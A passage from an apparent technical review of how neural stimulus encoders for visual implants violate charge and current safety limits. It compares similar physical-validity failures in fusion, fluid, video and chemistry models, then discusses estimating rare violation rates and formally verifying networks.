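The duration penalty, for example, reduced charge violations compared with R-DSE-L but increased total current violations. This is probably because a shorter pulse needs more current to produce the same brightness, if that is what "pulse duration modulating amplitude" means. Suppose 50 electrodes each deliver 100 µA for 7 milliseconds per phase. Each phase carries 700 nC, above the limit of 628 nC, while the total current is 5 mA, within the limit of 6 mA. If the encoder shortens the phases to 4 milliseconds and raises the current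 to 150 µA to compensate, the charge falls to 600 nC, which is within the limit, but the total current rises to 7.5 mA, which exceeds it.

The frequency penalty had the best overall result, lowering the loss by 14% relative to R-DSE-L, from 0.0625 to 0.0537, and reducing the total number of violations. The duration penalty raised the loss by 12%, and Downing and colleagues say it had only a limited effect on unsafe pulses. They attribute the difference to the way pulse duration and frequency combine as charge accumulates.

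That explanation is incomplete, because frequency doesn't appear in their charge limit, and the timing condition treats frequency and duration symmetrically. It is equivalent to

$$p_i f_i \le 500$$

with $p_i$ in milliseconds and $f_i$ in hertz. A 6-millisecond phase at 100 hertz gives 600, which is impossible. Reducing either the phase or the frequency by 20% gives 480, which fits.

Another possible explanation comes from the forward model. In the 2023 version, frequency affects only brightness, which the encoder can also control through amplitude. Pulse duration is the only setting that changes a phosphene's elongation. An encoder can therefore reduce its frequencies with little effect on the image, but if it shortens its pulses, it loses control over shape. This would explain why the duration penalty raised the loss, but not why the frequency penalty lowered it. The frequency penalty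 may have made training easier, or that training run may have reached a lower loss by chance.

Raising the amplitude to make up for a lower frequency has its own drawback, because it can increase the charge in each pulse. The 2022 encoder expressed amplitude as a multiple of the threshold, the current needed to see a phosphene. If the 2023 brightness formula uses the same unit, then for a patient in the middle of each parameter range, an electrode at twice the threshold and 40 hertz would need about 4.4 times the threshold to keep the same brightness at 20 hertz. At a constant pulse duration, the charge per pulse would more than double.

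This may be why the encoder with both penalties had fewer impossible pulses but more charge violations than R-DSE-L. The frequency penalty alone could have had the same side effect. Downing and colleagues say the encoder with both penalties improved both image quality and safety, but they don't state in the text whether its charge violations fell.

An encoder with fewer total violations isn't necessarily safer. Suppose one encoder produces 10,000 timing violations and 100 charge violations, and another produces 1,000 timing violations and 900 charge violations. The second has a much lower total but nine times as many charge violations. Some of the timing violations may also be at electrodes with zero current. Developers should therefore compare the counts for each limit separately.

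Clipping the frequency gave the largest reduction in impossible pulses and raised the loss by only 0.5%. A frequency ceiling guarantees that phases up to a certain length will fit. At 100 hertz, for example, that length is 5 milliseconds. Longer phases could still fail, and clipping the frequency does not limit charge or total current.

### Loss and violations across five encoders

Downing and colleagues also plotted the violation counts of the five later retinal encoders against their validation losses. Encoders with a lower loss tended to have fewer total current violations but more charge violations. Choosing the encoder with the lowest loss would therefore tend to reduce one kind of violation and increase the other.

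Five encoders are too few to establish either trend. A random ordering of five has a 1.7% chance (2 in 120) of matching the order of the losses exactly or in reverse, and an 8.3% chance of doing so with at most one neighbouring pair swapped. Downing and colleagues made four such plots, one for each of the three violation types they found and one for the total, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a trend by chance.

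The encoder with the duration penalty may also account for much of both trends. It has the highest loss by a clear margin, and it has fewer charge violations but more total current violations than R-DSE-L. The encoder with both penalties somewhat strengthens the evidence for the charge trend, since it has a lower loss and more charge violations than R-DSE-L.

Even if the trends are real, they do not show that improving the predicted image causes charge violations. Each penalty changes the encoder's settings, which affect both the loss and the violations. Lowering the loss another way, such as by using better training images, might affect safety differently.

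Validation loss was sometimes a useful guide. Among the five later encoders, a developer choosing the lowest loss would have selected the one with the frequency penalty, which also had fewer violations than R-DSE-L. If the developer had included the original encoder and accepted its listed loss, the same rule would have selected the original, which had the most violations.

### The cortical encoders and their charge ceiling

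The three cortical encoders, whose pulse settings are fixed, produced no impossible pulses. They had fewer total current violations than the retinal encoders but more charge and active-electrode violations. These comparisons mix different limits and electrode counts, so they do not show which kind of implant is safer.

The cortical encoders violated the charge safety limit because their permitted output range extends 6.7% beyond it. Downing and colleagues report an output ceiling of 21.76 nC and a safety limit of 20.4 nC. These values correspond to 128 µA and 120 µA with the 170-microsecond pulse that appears to underlie the limit.

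A developer could find this mismatch without fuzzing by multiplying the largest possible amplitude by the pulse duration and comparing the result with the limit. Lowering the ceiling to 120 µA would prevent all of these charge violations. It would probably have little effect on the image, because in the forward model by van der Grinten and colleagues, 128 µA activates a patch of cortex 0.87 millimetres across, compared with 0.84 millimetres at 120 µA.

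The tests also showed that the encoder used the top of its output range, which the calculation cannot show. When an electrode exceeded the charge limit, its output was most often at the ceiling. The mismatch therefore affects the encoder's actual outputs. This also suggests that a higher ceiling might have led to larger violations.

The cortical encoder's many charge violations are therefore weak evidence that it learned a dangerous behaviour, since they mainly reflect one design setting. The retinal encoder's outputs have no explicit upper limit, so no comparable calculation would have revealed its violations in advance.

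### How severe the cortical violations were

Downing and colleagues sorted the basic cortical encoder's violations for one simulated patient into three levels. A violation is marginal up to 5% above the limit, moderate from 5% to 30%, and catastrophic beyond that. The table converts these levels into physical units and adds the highest value that 60 electrodes could reach at 128 µA each.

| Quantity | Limit | Marginal | Moderate | Catastrophic | Highest possible |
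|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge per phase | 20.4 nC | up to 21.42 nC | up to 26.52 nC | above 26.52 nC | 21.76 nC |
| Total current | 3.6 mA | up to 3.78 mA | up to 4.68 mA | above 4.68 mA | 7.68 mA |
| Active electrodes | 30 | 31 | 32 to 39 | 40 or more | 60 |

For total current and active electrodes, more severe violations were less common. Charge showed the opposite pattern because its violations clustered at the ceiling, 6.7% above the limit. This is just inside the moderate range, and the ceiling prevents larger violations.

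Some stimuli are also counted under more than one type of violation. A catastrophic total current requires at least 37 electrodes at 128 µA, so any stimulus that reaches it also exceeds the limit of 30 active electrodes.

These levels are illustrative, and Downing and colleagues say that the clinical effects at each level are unknown. The uncertainty in the limits far exceeds the differences between levels. If the damage threshold of about 4 nC for microelectrodes applies to long-term use, a 20 nC stimulus that passes the test is almost as dangerous as a 21.76 nC stimulus that fails. Weak currents also count towards the electrode limit, so 40 active electrodes would be a catastrophic violation even if ten of them had no effect.

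Downing and colleagues give no similar breakdown for the retinal encoders, where it would be more informative because the outputs have no explicit ceiling. They call the original retinal encoder's outputs "catastrophic", but their evidence is the number of violations. Half a million pulses that each exceed a limit by 1% would be a very different problem from half a million that exceed it tenfold.

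### Fewer active electrodes, stronger currents

The two cortical variants that account for interactions between electrodes are C-Viseon-CL, which has the penalty, and C-Viseon-COA, which has the altered forward model.

| Encoder | Validation loss | Active-electrode violations | Reported effect on current |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Viseon | 0.074 | baseline | baseline |
| C-Viseon-CL | 0.083 | fewer | lower total current |
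| C-Viseon-COA | 0.088 | fewer | larger unsafe amplitudes |

Downing and colleagues report in their results that both C-Viseon-COA variants had fewer active-electrode violations than the basic encoder. They write in their discussion that models with interaction terms, such as these, "tended to amplify unsafe amplitudes". Both statements can be true because they concern different limits.

For example, suppose the basic encoder activates 40 electrodes at 80 µA with a 170-microsecond pulse. Each electrode delivers 13.6 nC, and the total current is 3.2 mA. This stimulus breaks only the limit on the number of active electrodes. If C-Viseon-COA represents the same image with 28 electrodes at 125 µA, it meets that limit, and its total current of 3.5 mA is also acceptable. But each electrode now delivers 21.25 nC, which exceeds the limit on charge per electrode.

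An encoder might learn this pattern to avoid unwanted interactions between neighbouring electrodes. If the electrodes strengthen one another's effects, activating many of them could make the phosphenes spread too far. Using fewer electrodes, farther apart, would reduce this, but each would need more current to cover the same part of the image. This is only a possible explanation, because Downing and colleagues do not describe the layout of the active electrodes. Their text also gives no charge counts for the two variants.

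The charge limit may also miss risks from interactions between electrodes. The safety check uses the current that the encoder specifies for each electrode. If neighbouring currents combine in the tissue, neurons between two active electrodes may receive stronger stimulation than either electrode's value suggests. Two stimuli with the same charge at each electrode could then carry different risks, and the check would not distinguish them.

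### How far the results extend

No other research group appears to have repeated these tests. Granley and Michael Beyeler helped develop the original retinal encoder and co-wrote the fuzzing study, so the team is less likely to have misunderstood the encoder, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults. Their involvement doesn't replace an independent test, which the public code should make easier. The cortical encoder came from a different group, so the finding that encoders can exceed limits applies to more than one laboratory's designs.

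Each variant also has only one trained network, so underspecification could explain some of the differences in violations. The large difference between the original encoder and R-DSE-L is unlikely to be due only to chance. The smaller differences among the penalised encoders are less certain.

The comparison does not include a conventional encoder. The one Granley and colleagues used in 2022 fixes the frequency at 20 hertz and each phase at 0.45 milliseconds, so it can never specify an impossible pulse, and it would exceed the retinal charge limit only at a very large current. But a bright photograph could make it activate all 225 electrodes, which would exceed the limit on active electrodes and perhaps the limit on total current. Including this encoder would have shown which failures come from machine learning and which can occur with any method that converts unrestricted images into currents.

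The search can find many similar violations, so its counts do not show how often an encoder would fail in use. They are better evidence that a type of failure exists, or that one encoder fails far more readily than another under the same search.

All of these results come from simulation. Nobody delivered the unsafe stimuli to tissue or a physical stimulator, so the tests do not show what harm the stimuli would cause. The *Neuron* experiment with a blind participant used none of the nine encoders, so it does not show whether any of them would be safe in a patient.

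## The same failure in other models that output physical quantities

Networks in fusion research, gas dynamics, fluid flow, video generation and chemistry have also scored well while producing outputs that break physical rules. As with the stimulus encoders, the score didn't measure a property that researchers could check separately. The problem therefore isn't limited to visual prostheses, but published failures don't show how common it is, because researchers are more likely to write about a network that fails a physical check than one that passes.

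### Laser pulses for fusion

In one approach to fusion energy, lasers compress a small pellet of fuel until its atoms fuse. The result depends on how the power of the laser pulse rises and falls over about 3 nanoseconds. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained to design this pulse. Each network takes 12 desired outcomes, such as the energy yield, and five properties of the pellet. It outputs the laser's power at 256 points in time.

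The researchers trained the pulse network much like a stimulus encoder. The physics simulator, LILAC, is too slow to run during training, so they first trained a surrogate on its results, with an average error of 1.4%. They then froze the surrogate, which has the same role as an encoder's forward model, and trained the pulse network to make the surrogate's predictions match the desired outcomes.

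A network can satisfy the surrogate without satisfying the physics. Let $m$ be the desired outcomes, $S(l)$ the surrogate's prediction for pulse $l$, and $L(l)$ the simulator's result. Then

$$\Big|\,\lVert S(l)-m\rVert-\lVert L(l)-m\rVert\,\Big|\;\le\;\lVert S(l)-L(l)\rVert$$

The left side is the difference between the error used in training and the true error. The right side is the surrogate's own error for that pulse. A pulse with a training error of 1 has a true error of at most 3 if the surrogate is off by 2 units, but its true error could be 31 if the surrogate is off by 30. A low average error therefore gives little protection, as with the encoders that Granley and colleagues trained on surrogates.

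The loss has two further terms to discourage this. A reconstruction term compares each generated pulse with a reference pulse, the simulated pulse that originally produced the desired outcomes. An energy penalty applies when the generated pulse has more energy than the reference pulse. Encoder training has no equivalent of the reconstruction term because it has no reference stimulus for each image.

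Luna Gutierrez and colleagues varied the balance between the reconstruction term and the surrogate term, keeping the weight of the energy penalty constant. When they removed the reconstruction term, the network failed to learn physically viable pulses, so the surrogate and the energy penalty were evidently not enough to keep the pulses realistic. The team left that setting out of their results and gave no figures for how the pulses failed.

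They also removed the energy penalty from three kinds of network. The diffusion network refines random noise into a pulse, while the LSTM and the transformer build the pulse one point at a time. Excess energy is the average percentage by which a pulse's energy exceeds that of its reference, counting pulses below the reference as zero.

| Network | Outcome error with penalty | Outcome error without | Excess energy with penalty | Excess energy without |
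|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 1.93% | 1.99% | 1.59% | 3.21% |
| LSTM | 1.65% | 1.85% | 0.66% | 0.78% |
| Transformer | 1.94% | 2.10% | 0.95% | 0.94% |

For the diffusion network, the excess energy doubled while the outcome error rose by only 0.06 percentage points. A developer checking only the outcome error would probably have missed the change. The other two networks changed little, perhaps because their pulses match the reference pulses much more closely and so have similar energy anyway.

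A pulse can exceed the reference energy and still be within the laser's operating limits. The researchers checked caps on peak power and total energy separately, and none of the six kinds of network they trained with the full loss exceeded either cap. This result covers ordinary requests, and they caution that the energy penalty doesn't guarantee feasible pulses when someone requests unusual outcomes.

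The researchers also ran pulses from the two best networks through LILAC itself. The errors were 2.07% for the diffusion network and 2.01% for the LSTM, only slightly higher than those calculated with the surrogate, so neither network was exploiting the surrogate much on ordinary requests. The diffusion network's pulses also stayed about as close to the training data as the test pulses did.

The result was different in a more demanding test, in which the researchers started from 60 pulses that already performed well and asked each network for 10% more energy yield. For each pulse, they generated 20 candidates and chose the one with the highest predicted gain among those predicted to meet the target. In LILAC, the LSTM's chosen pulses improved the yield by only 2.79% on average. If every chosen pulse met that requirement, the surrogate overestimated their average gain by at least seven percentage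 points.

The diffusion network did much better, with an average gain of 17.74%, but about one in seven of its pulses still missed the target. Choosing the highest of 20 predictions favours pulses that the surrogate scores too highly. The researchers could discover this because they had a more accurate simulator to check against, but encoder developers have no comparable simulator of a patient's vision.

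### Shock waves in a gas

In a shock wave, a gas becomes much denser over a short distance. In *Learning Rarefied Gas Dynamics with Physics-Enforced Neural Networks*, Roohi, Shoja-Sani and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict five properties of a gas across such a wave at five times the speed of sound. Density and temperature should never fall across the wave, and velocity should never rise.

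The researchers first trained the network only to reduce the mean squared error. The training and validation losses fell quickly and stayed close together, which developers usually take as a sign that a network has not just memorised its training data. But for a gas with a viscosity ratio of 50, which was not in the training data, the network predicted oscillations that would not occur in the real gas.

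Mean squared error can miss such oscillations because it measures the size of an error, not its effect on the slope. Suppose the true density rises smoothly from 0.90 to 0.92, and the prediction adds ten waves with an amplitude of 0.01. The waves add only 0.00005 to the mean squared error, but they make the predicted density fall in ten places.

Roohi and colleagues then added penalties for slopes in the wrong direction and for profiles that don't level off far from the shock. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variation in the true values that the predictions account for, where 1 is a perfect match.

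| Property | $R^2$ without physics penalties | $R^2$ with physics penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.982 | 0.9991 |
| Velocity | 0.994 | 0.9997 |
| Temperature | 0.992 | 0.9994 |
| Stress difference | 0.950 | 0.9976 |
| Heat flux | 0.926 | 0.9944 |

The oscillations disappeared and the unexplained variation fell by a factor of 13 to 23, so improving physical validity also made the predictions more accurate. The penalties may not explain all of the improvement, since the researchers also mention feature engineering (changes to how they present the inputs to the network). They show the oscillations in plots but do not count them, so it is unclear how often the first network broke the rules.

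### Testing relations instead of answers

Both checks relied on simulations for the right answer, but a simulation of new conditions may take too long to run. Metamorphic testing works without one, by running a program on two related inputs and checking whether the outputs are related in the same way. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to networks that predict how a fluid flows past a cylinder.

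One of their tests flips the channel from top to bottom, which should flip the predicted flow and change nothing else. On ordinary test data, the network's median error for one time step was 0.022, or about 2% of the size of the flow. The mismatch between the flipped and original predictions was 0.74, about 34 times as large. The two figures measure different quantities, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but a low prediction error clearly did not mean that the network had learned the symmetry.

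Part of the mismatch came from the test, because the network represents the channel as a mesh of points that did not line up with their mirror images. Li and colleagues then built a perfectly symmetrical mesh, on which the mismatch was 1.10. Six trained versions of the network failed this test on all three inputs. A network with a different architecture also failed. Unlike the training data, the symmetrical mesh had no cylinder in it, so this test confirms that the symmetry is missing but does not measure how large the error would be in normal use.

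The tester also has to choose relations that apply to the data. In the cylinder data, the fluid keeps a constant density, so the volume flowing into any small region should equal the volume flowing out. Air moving past a wing at close to the speed of sound does not follow this rule, because its density changes. In the researchers' airfoil data, density typically varied by a factor of 2.25 across the flow, so they rejected the relation there. Even for the cylinder, their calculation found an apparent imbalance in the reference flow, because the mesh was coarse. They could therefore test only whether the network made the imbalance much worse, and it did not.

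Li and colleagues also deliberately introduced ten faults, and their relations detected five. One undetected fault set the vertical velocity to zero everywhere, which is badly wrong but still looks the same after a flip. The tests caught this fault when it affected only part of the flow, even 99% of it. An output can therefore satisfy every relation in a test and still be wrong, much as a stimulus can satisfy all four safety conditions and still be harmful.

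Checking an implant's safety limits doesn't require this method, but relations could help test properties that have no agreed formula, such as whether two nearly identical camera frames produce similar stimuli.

### Video that looks real but breaks physical laws

Generated video is usually judged by how real it looks. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that instead compares generated videos with recordings of real physical experiments. The researchers filmed 66 experiments, such as a line of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They gave eight video models the start of each experiment and had them generate the next five seconds. They then compared the location, timing and amount of movement, as well as the pixels, with the real recording. They set the scale so that a second real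 recording of the same experiment would score 100.

The best model scored 29.5. To measure realism, the researchers had a separate AI model identify the generated video in pairs of real and generated videos. It was right 55.6% of the time for OpenAI's Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and at least 74.8% for every other model. By this measure, Sora produced the most realistic videos, but it had the lowest physics score, 10.0. Across all eight models, realism and physics scores were not significantly correlated, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

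Some of the failures are obvious to a viewer. In one video from another model, Runway Gen 3, someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water, and a candle appears from nowhere and catches fire. Sora scored lower partly because it often cut to a new camera angle despite instructions to keep the camera still, although a cut breaks no physical law.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) examined the benchmark's 198 test videos and found unclear instructions for 69 and irrelevant movement in 59. It corrected both problems and changed how the score is calculated. On the new version, six more recent models scored between 25 and 35. Clearer instructions alone raised Sora 2's score from 15.7 to 26.5, so the original wording had made the model look less capable than it was.

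Because the formula changed, these scores can't be compared directly with the 29.5 from 2025. On the original benchmark, the highest score Rädsch and colleagues knew of in June 2026 was 62.6, more than twice the earlier best. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) also describes recent models as much better than those in the first study. But generated videos still differ from real recordings far more than two real recordings differ from each other.

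Physics-IQ is also a less direct test than checking the encoder's safety conditions. It compares each video with one recorded outcome, so a different but physically possible outcome loses points. It doesn't check whether energy or momentum stays constant. Developers now tune their models to do well on it, so a higher score may become weaker evidence that a model follows physical laws in general.

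### Drug molecules and atomic forces

Docking software predicts how a drug molecule fits into a protein. The usual score is the distance between the predicted position and the one found by experiment. A distance of up to 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) counts as a success. *PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2024) added checks for impossible geometry, such as bonds of the wrong length or atoms that overlap with the protein.

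DiffDock, a neural network, succeeded in 38% of cases on recent protein structures when judged by distance alone, but in only 12% when the molecule also had to pass the geometry checks. About two thirds of its apparent successes were physically implausible. AutoDock Vina, a conventional program that calculates how well the atoms fit together, dropped only from 60% to 58%.

AlphaFold 3 later achieved much higher accuracy on this benchmark, but its developers reported in 2024 that 4.4% of its predictions still had the wrong chirality, meaning that some atoms were arranged as a mirror image of the real molecule. This happened even though they penalised the error when choosing between candidate predictions.

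Networks that predict the forces between atoms have a related problem. *Forces are not Enough* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that a low force error on test data did not reliably lead to a stable simulation. A simulation uses the predicted forces to move the atoms a tiny distance, then repeats the calculation many times. Small errors can push the atoms into arrangements unlike the training data, where the predictions are worse, until the simulated molecule falls apart.

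Fu and other colleagues returned to the problem in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (2025), testing whether each network conserved energy during a simulation. Among networks that passed, lower test error more reliably meant more accurate predictions of material properties. It could likewise make sense for developers to discard encoders that break a safety limit before comparing the rest by validation loss.

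### A case where accuracy and validity went together

A model can also score well and produce physically valid outputs, especially when its designer builds some of the physics into the network. *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks* (Bonneville, Bieberdorf and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that predicts how liquid metal corrodes an alloy. Its outputs include the fraction of each metal at every point, which must lie between 0 and 1. The final layer can produce only values in this range, whatever the input.

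After each prediction, a separate program also finds the part of the alloy that the liquid has not reached and restores its original composition. The researchers judged the network by physical quantities such as how deep the liquid had penetrated and how much metal remained. Errors were typically below 5% over the time span covered in training. They stayed under 15% in an area twice as tall and over a period roughly three times as long.

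Limiting each output to its valid range enforces only one physical rule. Fractions of 0.7 for each of two metals are both in range, but they add up to 1.4, more than the whole. Similarly, an encoder can keep the current on each electrode within its limit while the total current exceeds its own limit.

### Differences from an implant

A mistake does much less harm in these other fields. According to Luna Gutierrez and colleagues, a badly designed laser pulse makes the fusion experiment perform worse but does not cause a runaway reaction, and each new design gets a safety review before use. A chemist can discard an impossible molecule before anyone makes it. But an implant may deliver many stimuli per second to living tissue, so nobody can review each one in advance.

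Violations are easier to detect in an implant than in a video, because the implant's limits are simple formulas, while measuring whether a video obeys physical laws is a research problem. But the implant's limits are less certain than bond lengths or the rule that a fraction lies between 0 and 1.

The failures also arose under different conditions. DiffDock produced impossible molecules in an ordinary benchmark, and the gas network's oscillations appeared at a viscosity ratio between two in its training data. The encoder produced impossible pulses only when given altered images. The other fields therefore strongly support checking physical properties on normal test data, but they provide less evidence about how often an encoder would produce an impossible pulse in daily use.

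## Estimating how often violations occur and proving that none can

Fuzzing can show that an encoder is able to produce an unsafe stimulus. A developer also needs to know how often this would happen in use, and whether a proof can rule it out. The answers can differ even for a tiny encoder with two pixels and one electrode, which sets the current in microamperes to

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(80x+60y-10)$$

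Here $x$ and $y$ are the brightness of the two pixels, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With a phase of 170 microseconds, the cortical limit of 20.4 nC allows a current of up to 120 µA. When both pixels are white, the current is 130 µA and the charge is 22.1 nC, which exceeds the limit. If every combination of brightness is equally likely, about 1% of images exceed the limit. If the camera rarely records two bright pixels together, the rate is much lower. No proof of safety can cover all images, because the all-white image breaks the limit. But if the processor caps brightness at 0.9, the current can't exceed 116 µA and the charge can't exceed 19.7 nC, so every image stays within the limit.

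### What a clean test shows

Suppose each image has the same probability $p$ of causing a violation, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ images all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call this result the rule of three. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but a rate above it would probably have produced at least one violation in the test.

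Downing and colleagues found no impossible pulses among 10,000 ordinary test images, which gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. An implant that processes 30 images a second handles 108,000 an hour, so this result is compatible with up to 32 impossible pulses an hour. To show that the rate is below one an hour, a developer would need to test about 324,000 images without finding a violation. A single violation in $n$ images would raise the bound to about $4.7/n$, and the developer would then need about 512,000 images.

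At 5 milliseconds per image, the retinal encoder could process 324,000 images in 27 minutes. Finding that many independent images is harder. Three hours of video contain 324,000 frames, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so if one passes, the next almost certainly will too.

Suppose the view changes every ten seconds, and all 300 frames of a view pass or fail together. Three hours of video then provide only 1,080 independent tests, and the upper bound is one unsafe view, or 300 unsafe stimuli, per hour. The developer should therefore count views rather than frames, preferably from different homes and days.

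The bound also applies only to images from the same source as the test images. Suppose 1% of the images in daily use contain strong glare, the test set has none, and half of the glare images cause violations. The implant would then produce 540 unsafe stimuli per hour, even if the test found no violations.

Choosing an encoder by its test result weakens the bound as well. If ten encoders all have a true violation rate equal to the 95% bound, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows no violations in its test. The developer should test the chosen encoder again on new images.

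### Estimating the rate of rare violations

Measuring a rate takes far more images than putting an upper bound on it. With plain random sampling, the typical relative error is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so an error of 10% requires around 100 violations. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the equivalent rule that a failure probability near $10^{-r}$ requires about $10^{r+2}$ samples. For a rate of one violation an hour, the developer would need 10.8 million independent images.

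Importance sampling reduces this number by testing suspicious inputs more often and then correcting for the imbalance. If $P$ is the distribution of images in use and $Q$ is the distribution that the tester samples from, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[x_i\text{ causes a violation}\big]\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

For example, suppose one image in 1,000 contains glare, 1% of the glare images cause violations, and no other images do. The true rate is 1 in 100,000. If a tester samples 10,000 images and half of them contain glare, each glare image has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. About 50 images would cause violations, and the estimate would be about $50\times0.002/10{,}000$, which equals the true rate. Plain sampling would need about five million images to find as many violations.

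The best $Q$ would sample only failures, in proportion to how often each occurs in use, but the tester doesn't know where the failures are. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates the error rates of language models on nearly solved benchmarks, approximates this $Q$ in rounds. Each round samples from the current $Q$ and then shifts $Q$ towards the inputs that failed. The method also draws some samples from $P$. If these make up a tenth of the sample, no weight can exceed 10, so a single unexpected failure is less likely to dominate the estimate.

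Mixing can still miss an unknown type of failure. If dim images in the earlier example also caused one violation per 100,000 images, the 5,000 images without glare would probably include none of these violations, and the estimate would be half the true rate. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows this error on a problem with three separate failure regions. A competing method missed one region and gave a biased estimate, and sampling from a broader distribution helped to find the missing region.

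A tester could use fuzzing to decide where to concentrate the samples, but the estimate might then leave out any region the search missed. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common failure-search methods usually cover only a limited part of the failure space. It develops an importance-sampling estimate with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples. Like the rule of three, the guarantee involves two probabilities, the failure rate and the confidence in the bound.

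*Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) gives an example from civil engineering. It uses a neural network to calculate whether a slope collapses when soil strength varies from place to place. Importance sampling with 300 samples gave a failure probability of 0.00091, with an interval from 0.00065 to 0.0012. Plain sampling of 300 slopes would probably have found no collapses.

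Extrapolating from ordinary slopes by fitting a lognormal curve to the random sample was less accurate, giving a probability 2.7 times as high. A developer could make a similar mistake by fitting a curve to an encoder's violation proportions and using it to estimate how often they exceed 1. The method of calculating each slope's stability mattered even more. A conventional method gave safety factors only about 4% higher than a detailed simulation did, but its failure probability was 0.00011, roughly an eighth of the network's estimate. Small errors near a limit can therefore greatly change the estimated rate of a rare event.

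Another approach is to make failures more common. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) does this with safety-trained language models. It alters the models to increase the failure rate, measures how the rate changes, and extrapolates back to the original models. With about 1,000 labelled outputs and an unlabelled scan, it estimates rates down to about 1 in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of outputs to measure directly.

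These methods would save less with an encoder, because it takes little compute to run and its violations are easy to label. They would help most when realistic images are expensive to collect. Importance sampling still requires the tester to know how often each kind of image occurs in use. If glare is ten times as common as the tester assumed, the estimated rate of glare violations will be a tenth of the true rate.

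### Climbing towards a violation

A tester who has the encoder's weights can search for violations more directly, by following the gradient of a chosen quantity, such as the charge at one electrode. A program calculates this gradient in much the same way as during training, except that it keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. A common method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

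$$x\leftarrow\Pi\big(x+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla g(x))\big)$$

where $g$ is the quantity to increase, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ returns any pixel outside its permitted range to the nearest allowed value. Despite the name, the search moves uphill here.

In the two-pixel encoder, brightening either pixel raises the current, with slopes of 80 and 60. When both pixels have a brightness of 0.5, the current is 60 µA. Raising both by 0.25 brings the current to 95 µA, and a second increase of the same size brings it to 130 µA, which exceeds the limit. A program that tried random images would need 96 attempts on average to find a violation.

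The retinal encoder also takes 13 patient parameters, whose units and ranges differ from those of the pixels. Zhang and Sui handle such differences by scaling each input's step to its permitted range. If the step is 10% of the range, for example, a search takes about ten steps to cross any input's range.

Gradient search can also get stuck. If both pixels of the small encoder are black, the value inside the ReLU is −10 and the output is zero. Making a pixel slightly brighter still gives zero, so the gradient gives the search no direction. Fuzzing could move the image out of this flat area through random changes. The limit on active electrodes causes a similar problem because the count changes in whole numbers and has no useful slope. Fuzzing works with such limits, doesn't need access to the encoder's weights, and can use realistic changes such as blur or rotation. Unrestricted gradient steps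 often produce patterns that a camera would be unlikely to record.

Gradient search can find many counterexamples, inputs that violate a stated property of a network, but it misses some. In an annual competition, programs called verifiers try to prove such properties or find counterexamples. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a deliberately simple verifier, which searches only with PGD, found 1,007 counterexamples in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182.

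One set of 60 problems included counterexamples designed to be hard for projected gradient descent (PGD) to find. The simple verifier found none of them, while the winner found 45. A failed gradient search is therefore weak evidence that an encoder is safe.

### Bounding every output at once

A proof has to cover every image in a stated set, including untested ones. The simplest method, interval bounds, replaces each input with its full range and calculates the range of each result. In the two-pixel encoder, $80x$ lies between 0 and 80, and $60y$ lies between 0 and 60. Their sum minus 10 lies between −10 and 130, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 130 µA.

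If the largest possible value is below the limit, the calculation proves that no image in the set can cause a violation. Here it is above the limit, and two white pixels do reach it. In a larger network, however, the calculated maximum is often higher than any image can produce. The expression

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(100x-100x)$$

is always zero. Interval bounds treat its two terms separately, with $100x$ between 0 and 100 and $-100x$ between −100 and 0. The calculated maximum is therefore 100 µA, which would require the same pixel to be white in one term and black in the other. If the encoder also added a constant 30 µA inside the ReLU, its true output would always be 30 µA, but the bound would be 130 µA. The calculation would then fail to prove the limit for a perfectly safe encoder.

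In a real network, thousands of neurons depend on the same pixels, so such errors can grow from layer to layer. Limits on the whole array introduce another error, since adding the maximum currents of all 225 retinal electrodes overestimates the maximum total if no single image can drive every electrode to its maximum.

Verifiers tighten the bounds in two main ways. They track how each neuron depends on the inputs, which makes the two terms above cancel, and they divide a problem into smaller cases. Splitting $x$ into a dark half and a bright half reduces the interval bound from 100 to 50 µA. But dividing each of an image's 2,401 pixels into two ranges would create $2^{2401}$ cases, so verifiers often split on whether a neuron is on or off instead. A ReLU outputs zero when off and leaves its input unchanged when on, so it has a simple formula in each case. The winning verifier combines both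 techniques and runs them on graphics processors.

### What current verifiers can handle

The retinal encoder's 45 million weights do not by themselves rule out formal verification. The table compares the encoder with networks from the competition and shows the winner's results.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Range covered by one property | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | altered versions of one photograph | 18 proofs in 18 problems |
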